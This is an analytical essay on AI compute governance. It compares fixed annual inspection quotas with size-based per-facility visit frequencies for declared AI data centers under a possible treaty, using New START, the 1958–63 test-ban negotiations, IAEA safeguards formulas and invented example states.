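# Fixed annual quotas versus per-facility frequency rules for inspecting declared AI data centers

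## What an inspection rule for declared AI data centers has to settle

Developers train large AI models in data centers, on thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks or months. Several researchers have proposed that states limit this training by treaty and let inspectors visit the data centers to check compliance. No such treaty exists. If states negotiate one, they will have to specify how often inspectors may or must visit.

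There are two simple ways to set the number of inspections. An annual quota fixes how many inspections may take place in a state each year, regardless of how many sites it has. A per-facility frequency rule sets how often inspectors visit each site according to its size, computing capacity or risk, so the national total is the sum of those visits. Nobody has tried either on AI data centers, so arguments about them must draw on arms control, arithmetic and draft agreements.

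### What a state declares

A declared data center is a site that a state has reported to the other parties, or to the treaty's inspection body, as holding AI chips that the treaty covers. The number of declared sites depends heavily on where the drafters set the cutoff for declaration.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with a very low threshold. The treaty covers any connected or co-located set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than humans.

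The cutoff follows from the draft's limits on training, which it measures in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a cluster just under the cutoff could therefore exceed the lower threshold without being monitored, but exceeding the upper one would be impractical.

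An annual quota keeps the number of visits the same whether the cutoff for declaring a site is 16 chips or 10,000. Under a per-facility rule, each newly covered site can add visits, so a low cutoff could make the total very large unless the smallest sites get very few. The draft partly addresses this by barring parties from scattering their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and by letting the treaty body order them to consolidate.

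In Scher and colleagues' scheme, inspectors would bring each party's register of covered chips to the site. The party submits this register within 120 days of the treaty's start, listing the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where these are available. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before it moves chips.

### What inspectors would check, and why anyone wants them there

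*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech visit in which inspectors travel to the data center, count the chips and set up security cameras. The main aim is to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Serial numbers help because a count alone would not reveal that chips had been swapped. Seals, which show whether anyone has opened or moved a piece of equipment, can cover some of the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, already has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras in place.

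Inspectors can count chips to learn what a site could do, but establishing what it has done is harder and requires records of use. In the method Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the operator keeps a registry of what the chips worked on. Inspectors check the registry, for instance by re-running a sample of the listed jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator must then show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run.

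Those accounts must be tight, because even a small unexplained share of a large site's chip-hours could be enough for a prohibited training run. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents has about 350 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose its records account for 98 percent of them. With the chips running at half their nominal speed, the other 2 percent would yield roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run. The unexplained hours might be too scattered across the year to use for a single run, but an inspector would want evidence of that.

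This is why some researchers doubt that inspections alone could catch unauthorized training runs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list inspections in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* as a way to assess a data center's size and check that its hardware follows the rules. They think catching unauthorized runs would probably also require chips that log their own activity.

Technology might one day make the visits unnecessary. A chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the response times would reveal its distance from them. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the monitoring features that engineers could build into chips or attach to them, and concludes that cheats will probably be able to get around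 these until much more research is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that checking compliance with rules on data centers looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often stand in for the missing technology. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims any expertise, concludes from the same gap that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites.

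Visits also serve a political purpose, because rivals do not believe each other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong objects to the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Cold War arms control went ahead without trust, using seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither side had to take the other's word.

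### Routine and challenge inspections

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site and requires no suspicion of a violation. A challenge inspection is a visit, often to an undeclared site, that a party demands because it suspects a violation.

Baker and colleagues separate accounting for the chips in known data centers from making sure that no one has a hidden data center. Routine inspections serve the first purpose. However many of them a treaty provides, they can expose a secret site only by revealing that chips have gone missing from a declared one. The choice between an annual quota and a per-facility frequency rule concerns these routine inspections.

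Scher and colleagues propose a procedure for challenge inspections modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A party with credible information can request an inspection, which the proposed treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve by consensus. The host state must then open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting party approve the inspectors. At most 20 such inspections may take place in one party's territory each year, unless the Council changes the limit.

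That cap of 20 may hardly matter for the two most important parties, the United States and China. If consensus includes the country under suspicion, either could block an inspection on its own territory, whether or not the cap had been reached.

A treaty that allows both routine and challenge inspections has to count them separately. If challenge inspections counted against the routine quota, a party with a real suspicion would have to give up routine inspections to investigate it.

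### Ceilings, minimums and the choice of site

The number of visits in an inspection rule can be a maximum or a minimum, and the two are easy to confuse. A maximum protects the host by limiting how many visits inspectors may make, though they are free to make fewer. New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed at most 18 inspections a year. A minimum requires inspectors to make a certain number of visits and the host to admit them. This protects the other parties if the inspectorate runs short of money or is reluctant to give offense.

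An annual quota is defined here as a maximum, while a frequency rule normally sets a minimum. But a treaty could instead set a national minimum, such as 18 visits a year in every state, or a per-site maximum, such as 12 visits a year. If a frequency rule gives more assurance than a quota, that may be because it matches visits to computing capacity, or simply because it makes visits compulsory, which a treaty could also do with a flat national number.

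The rule also has to settle who chooses the sites to inspect. Under a quota, the effectiveness of the inspections depends mostly on this choice. If the host chooses, all 18 visits can go to sites where it has nothing to hide. If the inspectors choose and announce their choice late, any declared site might be visited, and its operator has to act accordingly. A frequency rule settles most of this in advance because every site must receive a set number of visits, but someone still has to choose the dates. If inspectors always arrive in the first week of the quarter, the operator knows that no one will come for the other twelve.

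The rule also has to define what counts as a visit. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run above 10²² FLOP may start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved it in writing. If a treaty combined that requirement with an annual quota of 18 visits and counted each approval as one, a state with many such runs would use up its quota on approvals, leaving no visits for checking anything else.

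### Where matters stand in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the talks fall well short of inspections. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that there were no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps were important.

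US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the new US-China dialogue on AI had started, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

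The next step may not be a treaty. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that a process of at least one to two years will lead to a layered set of arrangements, such as technical channels between expert bodies, rather than a single arms control treaty. One obstacle it names is that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI.

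Researchers have gone further than governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, sets out three complementary approaches to checking AI commitments and acknowledges that the mechanisms vary in maturity. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors to monitor the leading labs comprehensively, using the companies' own logs as a main source.

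There is little guidance, though, on the number of visits. Scher and colleagues supply a full treaty text, but its verification articles cap only challenge inspections, at 20, and set no number for routine visits. For declared sites they ask for continuous on-site verification, which would largely remove the need to decide how often inspectors visit. Their draft therefore cannot serve as a precedent for a routine quota or for a table of visits by facility size.

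### An invented example

No real treaty supplies figures, so the three states below, their data centers and the visit numbers are invented, except for the quota of 18, which is taken from New START. Large sites hold about 800,000 H100-equivalents, medium sites 200,000 and small sites 40,000. Even the small sites are 2,500 times the cutoff in Scher and colleagues' draft, so the example assumes a treaty that exempts minor clusters.

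The annual quota allows 18 routine inspections per state. The per-facility frequency rule requires 12 visits a year to each large site, 4 to each medium site and 1 to each small site.

| Invented state | Large sites | Medium sites | Small sites | All sites | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Visits allowed by the quota | Visits required by the frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 8 | 22 | 30 | 60 | about 12 million | 18 | 214 |
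| State B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 1.24 million | 18 | 27 |
| State C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.36 million | 18 | 8 |

In the last two columns, the quota figure is a maximum and the frequency figure is a minimum. Inspectors could visit State A five times in a year, or not at all, and still comply with the quota, but 213 visits would be too few to comply with the frequency rule.

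## The case for a fixed annual quota per state

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear bases under annual quotas for most of the years between 1995 and 2020. The case for a quota for inspecting AI data centers rests mainly on that experience and on simple arithmetic.

Negotiators who choose a quota have to agree on only one number. Under a per-facility frequency rule, they must agree on how to measure a site's computing capacity, where one size class ends and the next begins, and how many visits each class gets. They may have to renegotiate all of this when faster chips arrive. A quota of 18 inspections a year doesn't change when an operator doubles the chips in a building, so nobody has to argue about which size class the building is in.

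A single number is also easy to explain to a legislature, and anyone can check the count of inspections against it. When the US Senate considered New START, the Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) listed the 18 yearly inspections among the main monitoring provisions, alongside data exchanges and unique identifiers for every missile and bomber. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reported that each country had carried out all 18 inspections in 2011 and five more since.

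Equal quotas suit governments that insist on equal treatment. In her foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* by Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, argues that states will accept an arms control regime only if it is completely reciprocal, so the US Air Force and Navy must put up with whatever access Washington demands in Russia. A quota makes reciprocity easy to see, though the same number of visits can burden states differently. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) warned that Moscow would not regard the burden as equal even if the obligations were. In the invented example, 18 visits could reach every site in State C three times but fewer than a third of the sites in State A.

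Because a quota is a maximum, the host knows in advance the most disruption it can face. Washington and Moscow both found many of the inspection rules in START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, too intrusive and too costly, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011). When the two presidents signed New START, the State Department (2010) promoted the new treaty's rules as simpler and cheaper. If inspectors spread 18 visits a year evenly over State A's 60 sites, each site would get a visit about once every 3.3 years.

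The quota's most important advantage for catching cheats is that inspectors can choose which sites to visit. The frequency rule requires 214 visits in State A, all assigned to particular sites before the year begins. Under the quota, inspectors can make each of their 18 visits at whichever site they choose.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators can fail to agree even on a single number. Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors. These visits would have resembled challenge inspections more than routine ones, because each would have followed a suspicious event. The bargaining over the number of visits is still the best-documented dispute about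 an inspection quota.

In early 1960 the United States proposed criteria that would have produced about 20 inspections a year, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, while the Soviet Union wanted a political decision on a specific number. The Kennedy administration's 1961 draft allowed 12 to 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, depending on how many seismic events remained unidentified, and applied the same formula to the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union would accept only three. In November 1961 it withdrew that offer, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, saying that the West wanted to send in spies.

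After the Cuban missile crisis both leaders tried again, but a misunderstanding hindered them. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had spoken informally with Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the Soviets thought Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev then wrote to accept the supposed offer, and Kennedy (1963) corrected him in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspections unnecessary and was offering two or three only for the sake of an agreement.

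The Americans came down to seven inspections a year. Some participants thought five was the logical compromise, but apparently neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues by agreeing to three.

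In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev and raised the possibility of a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could use more visits in one year and fewer in another (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). A 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the Western figure at 30 visits, or slightly more than four a year, which implies a period of about seven years. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three, saying the West would use the visits for espionage. The treaty the three governments signed that summer left underground tests legal and provided for no inspections.

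Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends the episode to anyone designing verifiable limits on AI. He argues that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and that each reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Five fits his reading well because its appeal was that it lay halfway between the two demands, which does not indicate how many secret tests inspectors would have caught.

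This history weakens the claim that one number is easy to agree on. The annual quota came to symbolize the two sides' other disagreements, and domestic opponents could easily see each concession. But the two sides also disagreed about how many automatic seismic stations to place in the Soviet Union, with Moscow offering three and Washington insisting on eight to ten, and they had not settled how inspectors would work. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and thought the rest would follow easily, while Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the rest first.

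A per-facility rule would not have spared them this argument. Somebody would still have to decide whether a large data center needs 6 or 12 visits a year, which is also a judgment about how much doubt is tolerable. With three size classes, there would be three such numbers to argue over. It also seems significant that the Americans started with a formula tied to seismic events and ended up bargaining over a flat number.

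### How New START's 18 inspections worked

START I had a more complicated system than its successor. It provided for 12 types of inspection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, and set annual quotas for three groups of them. Each side could make 28 visits a year under these quotas: 15 to check updated data at declared sites or to look at listed suspect sites, 10 to check the number of warheads on missiles, and 3 to confirm that former sites had closed. Within each group, it could visit any one facility at most twice a year. Other visits had no annual quota. For instance, inspectors could visit every declared site once at the start, and mobile missile bases after exercises.

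New START reduced the number of annual quotas to two. Each side could carry out up to ten Type One inspections a year at bases for long-range missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers. The inspectors compared the weapons at the base with the declared data, and could then pick one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but it had to cover each one separately so that the inspectors could still count them. Each side could also carry out up to eight Type Two inspections a year at places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots, repair facilities and test ranges. The host could have as little as 32 hours' notice.

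Critics could point out that New START's annual quota of 18 inspections was lower than START I's 28. The Obama administration answered that a Type One inspection did two jobs that START I had split between separate visits. Counted that way, ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections equal 28 of the old kind. There were also fewer sites to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists 35 in Russia, compared with 70 across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START I. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year" as under the earlier treaty.

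Whether Mullen was right depends on what counts as an inspection. The Congressional Research Service's site counts are slightly different, at 60 in Russia under START I and perhaps 34 under New START, but they show the same pattern.

| Source for the number of sites | START I visits per site | New START visits per site | New START, counting each Type One visit as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (70 and 35 sites) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
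| Congressional Research Service (60 and 34 sites) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Inspectors visited an average site only 13 to 29 percent more often than under START I. The rate nearly doubles only if each Type One visit counts as two. That method gives 28 visits a year, the same as under START I, so the whole increase comes from having fewer sites. Letting inspectors do more on each visit only made up for the cut from 28 visits to 18. A data center treaty could also combine tasks, by letting inspectors count chips, check seals and examine the operator's records in one trip. But it could not rely on having fewer sites, since companies are still building data centers.

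Some critics thought New START gave up too much. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, calls its verification far less effective than START I's. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quotes John Bolton, a former under secretary of state, on the loss of earlier requirements for inspections, missile test data and production monitoring. The production monitoring had included a permanent American presence at the Votkinsk missile plant.

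Supporters replied that the 18 visits were one part of a larger system. Each side declared the location of every missile and the number of warheads on it, watched the other with satellites, and reported movements as they happened. The two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the first 11 months. Inspectors checked whether the declarations were true. An annual quota for data centers would depend just as heavily on a good register of chips, because inspectors can learn little from 18 visits without a declaration to check.

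### The end of the inspections

Both governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but Russia refused to let inspections restart in 2022, and they never resumed. Schneider (2022) objected in *Trust Without Verification* that the United States had a legal right to inspect and that Russia had no veto, and suspected that Moscow was hiding something. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Washington revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

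The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension naive and argued that agreements nobody can enforce do nothing for American security. That complaint applies to any inspection rule, since a host can refuse 214 visits as easily as 18.

The quota did make it easier for the pandemic pause in inspections to continue. Because 18 was a maximum, a year without any inspections did not violate it. Under a compulsory minimum, both sides would have been in default by the end of the first year and would have had to waive the requirement openly or agree on a substitute.

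### Why a few random checks can deter cheating

During the New START debate, Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists used a calculation to argue that ten warhead inspections a year were enough for a force of hundreds of missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes this calculation at length. Oelrich conceded that ten inspections could not provide a statistical picture of Russia's forces. But Russia had already declared how many warheads each missile carried, so the inspectors only had to make a false declaration risky.

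Suppose Russia puts extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles and lies about it. If the inspectors check one missile at random, Russia has a 90 percent chance of getting away with the lie. It has an 81 percent chance of surviving two such checks (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Its chance of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of catching it. If Russia cheats on 20 percent of its missiles, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

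Those odds are for a single year, and they rise if the extra warheads stay in place. If a state cheats on 10 percent of its missiles, 20 checks over two years would have an 88 percent chance of exposing it, and 30 checks over three years would have a 96 percent chance.

The argument works because small violations hardly mattered. Oelrich chose 10 percent, reasoning that a difference of that size in the number of weapons would have no discernible military effect. In a force of 400 missiles, that means 40 dishonest declarations. If Russia lied about only one missile, ten checks would have a 2.5 percent chance of finding it, but a few extra warheads would not change the balance. If the inspectors missed something larger, the United States could quickly load reserve warheads onto its own missiles and bombers.

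According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials had since the 1970s judged treaties by whether they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Whether 18 inspections are enough therefore depends on the smallest violation that would do serious harm.

### One site among sixty

Some violations at data centers would be spread out enough for Oelrich's reasoning to apply. If an operator had given false serial numbers for 10 percent of the servers at a site, inspectors who checked 50 servers at random would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one false number. A Type One inspection allowed inspectors to open only one missile, but a data center treaty could allow enough checks per visit for 18 visits to test a great many declarations.

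A forbidden training run is different because it may need only one site. Even a small site in State A holds 40,000 H100-equivalents. At half their nominal speed, these would take about 14 hours to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore have no reason to involve a tenth of its data centers.

If one of State A's 60 sites is in violation and inspectors visit 18 different sites at random in a year, they have a 30 percent chance of reaching that site. The chance of reaching at least one violating site rises quickly if more sites are in violation.

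| Sites in violation, out of 60 | Chance that 18 random visits to different sites reach at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 6 | 90% |

These figures overstate what inspections would detect, because they measure only whether an inspector reaches the right building. An inspector who reaches a missile can count its warheads, but one who reaches the right data center may find no physical trace of a training run and only a false entry in the records.

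Inspectors also cannot rely on later years to make up for a low chance of reaching the violating site in the first. If they picked 18 of the 60 sites at random each year, that chance would rise to 51 percent over two years and 66 percent over three. These figures assume that the violation continues, as it would with extra warheads on a missile, but a training run can finish in weeks. Inspectors could instead avoid repeats and finish covering all 60 sites in the fourth year, but operators they had already visited would know that they would not be inspected again until the next round.

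A 30 percent risk of exposure might still deter a government that feared the consequences, but much depends on what it stands to gain. Daley points out that some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, so a modest secret advantage was worth little. He thinks a large enough lead in AI could be lasting and decisive. A government that believed this might accept a 70 percent chance of success.

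### Using intelligence to choose the sites

The best reply that a supporter of quotas can make is that inspectors do not have to choose at random what to inspect. The United States and Russia always used inspections together with satellites and other intelligence. In the test-ban talks, the purpose of the quota was to let each side investigate the events that looked most suspicious. Kennedy told Khrushchev that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be especially suspicious, and he wanted the right to use part of the quota there.

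The gain can be large. Suppose analysts list the 20 most suspicious sites in State A, with an 80 percent chance that the list includes the violating site. If inspectors spend all 18 visits on different sites from the list, they have a 72 percent chance (0.8 × 18/20) of visiting the violating site, compared with 30 percent if they choose sites at random. If the list has only a 50 percent chance of including the violating site, their chance falls to 45 percent, which is still better than choosing at random.

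The reliability of such a list is unknown. Daley notes that data centers and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure, and satellites can show that a building has grown or is giving off more heat, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. More useful clues might come from a whistleblowing employee or from purchase records that do not match the chip register.

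Spending every visit on the list would also be a mistake, because a government that guessed this could put the forbidden run in one of the 40 sites that are not on it. If inspectors spent 12 visits on the list and kept six for random checks among those 40, their chance of reaching the violating site would drop from 72 to 51 percent in the example, but no operator could count on avoiding inspection. They would also need to hold some visits back until late in the year, since a government could otherwise wait until the quota was spent before starting the run.

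Free choice also has a diplomatic advantage. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party would need the Executive Council's consent for a challenge inspection. Under a quota that let the inspecting party choose sites, it could send a routine inspection to any declared site that worried it, without accusing anyone or revealing what had made it suspicious. START I's cap of two visits a year to any one facility in each group would still allow this, but a rule requiring inspectors to spread their visits evenly would not.

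## The case for visit frequencies set by facility size

A site with 800,000 H100-equivalents can do in a day and a half the computation that would take a month at a site with 40,000. Under a per-facility frequency rule, inspectors visit the larger site far more often. The argument is that they should spend their time where the capacity to do harm is greatest.

In State A, the invented state with 60 sites, the eight large sites hold 53 percent of the computing capacity. Under an annual quota of 18 visits, inspectors who chose sites at random would reach two or three of those eight in an average year. They could pick the large sites on purpose, but the quota would not require it, and a cautious inspectorate might prefer sites where the host makes less trouble. The frequency rule requires 12 visits to every large site. Part of its advantage comes from requiring 214 visits in all instead of 18.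 But even with 18 visits, a rule that put size first could send inspectors to every large site twice and leave two visits for the other 52 sites.

The rule also covers new sites automatically. When State A declares another site with 200,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors must visit it four times a year, and nobody has to renegotiate the treaty. Under the quota, inspectors would have to spread the same 18 visits across 61 sites instead of 60.

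Nuclear inspectors already work on this scale. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). State A's 214 visits would be about 7 percent of that. Baker also sketches how inspectors could check chip registers, but only as a possibility and not as a policy suggestion.

### The IAEA's ceilings

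The closest precedent is nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's model for the safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, links the amount of routine inspection to the material at each site (paragraphs 78 to 82).

The agreement measures nuclear material in effective kilograms rather than by weight alone, because a few kilograms of plutonium are much closer to a bomb than a ton of natural uranium. Plutonium counts at its weight in kilograms. Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 90 percent make 81 effective kilograms, while 100 kilograms at 4 percent make 0.16. The multiplier is 0.0001 for natural uranium and 0.00005 for depleted uranium and thorium.

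The IAEA agreement then sets these limits, where E is the site's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater.

| Kind of site | Most routine inspection allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| Any site with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Larger reactors and sealed stores | 50 person-days each |
| Other larger sites with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
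| All other larger sites | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a site for up to eight hours. For sensitive materials, the square root makes the limit rise more slowly than the inventory. Quadrupling a plant's inventory from 225 to 900 effective kilograms only doubles the limit, from 450 to 900 person-days. Below 225 effective kilograms, the limit stays at 450 person-days, so the formula matters only for larger plants.

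All of these figures are ceilings. Paragraph 78 requires the IAEA to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and an account of the negotiations published by the IAEA lists the ceilings among the guarantees against undue interference. The allowances also seem to add up to a national total that the IAEA can distribute among sites, since paragraph 82 lets a state ask for talks if it thinks inspections are unduly concentrated on particular ones. That makes the arrangement closer to a scaled quota, a national limit that rises by formula, than to a list of compulsory visits. It is a good precedent for measuring inspection effort by size, but it does not guarantee visits to the largest sites.

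The IAEA's safeguards system from the 1960s came closer to a table of visits, though its numbers were also maximums. It allowed no routine inspections at a reactor with up to one effective kilogram of nuclear material and one a year at a reactor with up to five. Each further five effective kilograms added one visit, up to 12 a year at 60. Above 60, inspectors had a right of access at all times.

Facility size is a better basis for visit frequency at data centers than at nuclear sites. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each nuclear material, meaning how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a bomb. Its safeguards glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors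 have to check the materials with the shortest conversion times most often, because a visit after the parts exist is too late. Conversion time depends on the form of the material, while the quantity mainly affects how much there is to examine. At a data center, size affects both the inspectors' workload and how quickly they need to visit, since a larger site has more chips to check and can finish a forbidden training run sooner.

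### Steps or a smooth formula

Drafters could set visit frequency by size tier. For instance, a site with 10,000 to 99,999 H100-equivalents might get one visit a year, a site with 100,000 to 499,999 might get four, and a larger site might get 12. These cutoffs are invented, but they produce the visit numbers in the State A example.

The alternative to steps is a formula. A linear formula gives a site one visit a year for every 40,000 H100-equivalents. A square-root formula also gives one visit to a site with 40,000, but only two to a site with four times that capacity. Because the two formulas produce different national totals, the last two columns scale each to require 214 visits in State A, the same number as the steps.

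| Site size in H100-equivalents | Steps | Linear | Square root | Linear, 214 visits in all | Square root, 214 visits in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 200,000 | 4 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 800,000 | 12 | 20 | 4.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| All 60 sites in State A | 214 | 300 | 115 | 214 | 214 |

Fractions are no great problem, since 2.2 visits a year can mean 11 visits in five years.

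The better formula depends on what the inspectors fear. If a violation continues until the next visit exposes it, the damage is the computing done in the meantime, which equals the site's capacity multiplied by the time until that visit. If violations are equally likely at every site, the square-root formula gives the lowest average damage for a given number of visits. With 214 evenly spaced visits in State A, the average is about 27 percent lower than under the linear formula.

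A government that decides to cheat will pick the site where it can do the most computing before inspectors arrive. Under the square-root formula, that is a large site, where the gap between visits allows about 96,000 H100-equivalent-years of computing. The linear formula allows about 56,000 at every site, so the government gains nothing by choosing one site over another. No other way of distributing the 214 visits gives a lower worst case. For a treaty between rivals, that is a strong argument for the linear formula, or for steps that stay close to it.

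The number of chips to check on each visit is a separate matter. Baker gives a formula for how many randomly chosen chips inspectors must examine to have a given chance of finding a violation. For a 90 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 chips are missing, they must check about 8 chips at a site that declares 40,000, about 45 at one that declares 200,000 and about 183 at one that declares 800,000. The work rises roughly in proportion to the size of the site, but inspectors could do all of it in one longer visit. A treaty could follow the IAEA and set a budget in person-days for the checking, then base the number of visits on the longest acceptable gap between them.

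### What to measure

Any size rule needs a measure of size, and each candidate has drawbacks. Chips are the easiest to count, because inspectors can compare them with the register. But a new chip can do the work of several old ones, so a rule based on the number of chips would let an operator multiply a site's capacity without receiving more visits.

Converting each chip model into H100-equivalents by its peak FLOP per second fixes that. The treaty would have to specify the number format, because chips run faster with less precise numbers, and some models gain more from this than others. Peak speed also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter for training.

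Power use is harder to hide because a large data center needs a large grid connection or its own generators. Baker and colleagues include power meters among the devices that could help check what a data center is doing. But newer chips do more computing per watt, and cooling takes a share of the electricity, so sites with the same power reading can have very different computing capacities. Power readings work better as a check on the declaration. If a site draws much more power than its declared chips need, inspectors should ask why.

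Networked capacity, the computing power that can work together on one task, is the measure of size closest to what a training limit restricts. But operators can change the cabling between visits and link chips in different buildings.

The IAEA's 1960s table for reactors used the largest of three figures: the material on site, the annual throughput, and the maximum amount of bomb-usable material the reactor could produce in a year. A data center treaty could likewise use the number of declared chips or the number the site's power supply could run, whichever is larger. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents and power for 200,000 would then get four visits under the steps. Its operator would have some reason to object to inspections of empty halls, but could gain little by installing chips just after a visit.

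Developers could provide the underlying data in a report like the itemized list of all nuclear material that operators of nuclear sites must give the IAEA. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a similar confidential report on everything in a data center, including its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports.

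### Splitting a site to avoid visits

Size steps reward operators for staying just below a threshold. Under the example steps, a company with 520,000 H100-equivalents at one site would get 12 visits a year. If it moved 30,000 of them to another building and declared that building separately, it would get four visits a year at the first site and one at the second. The problem is worse at the bottom step, where a company could avoid all visits by dividing a site of 40,000 H100-equivalents into five sites of 8,000.

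INFCIRC/153 also has a sharp jump in its inspection limits. A plant with 5 kilograms of plutonium gets at most one routine inspection a year, while the ceiling for a plant with 6 kilograms is 450 person-days. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so two plants with 5 kilograms or less could together hold enough for one, although neither could alone.

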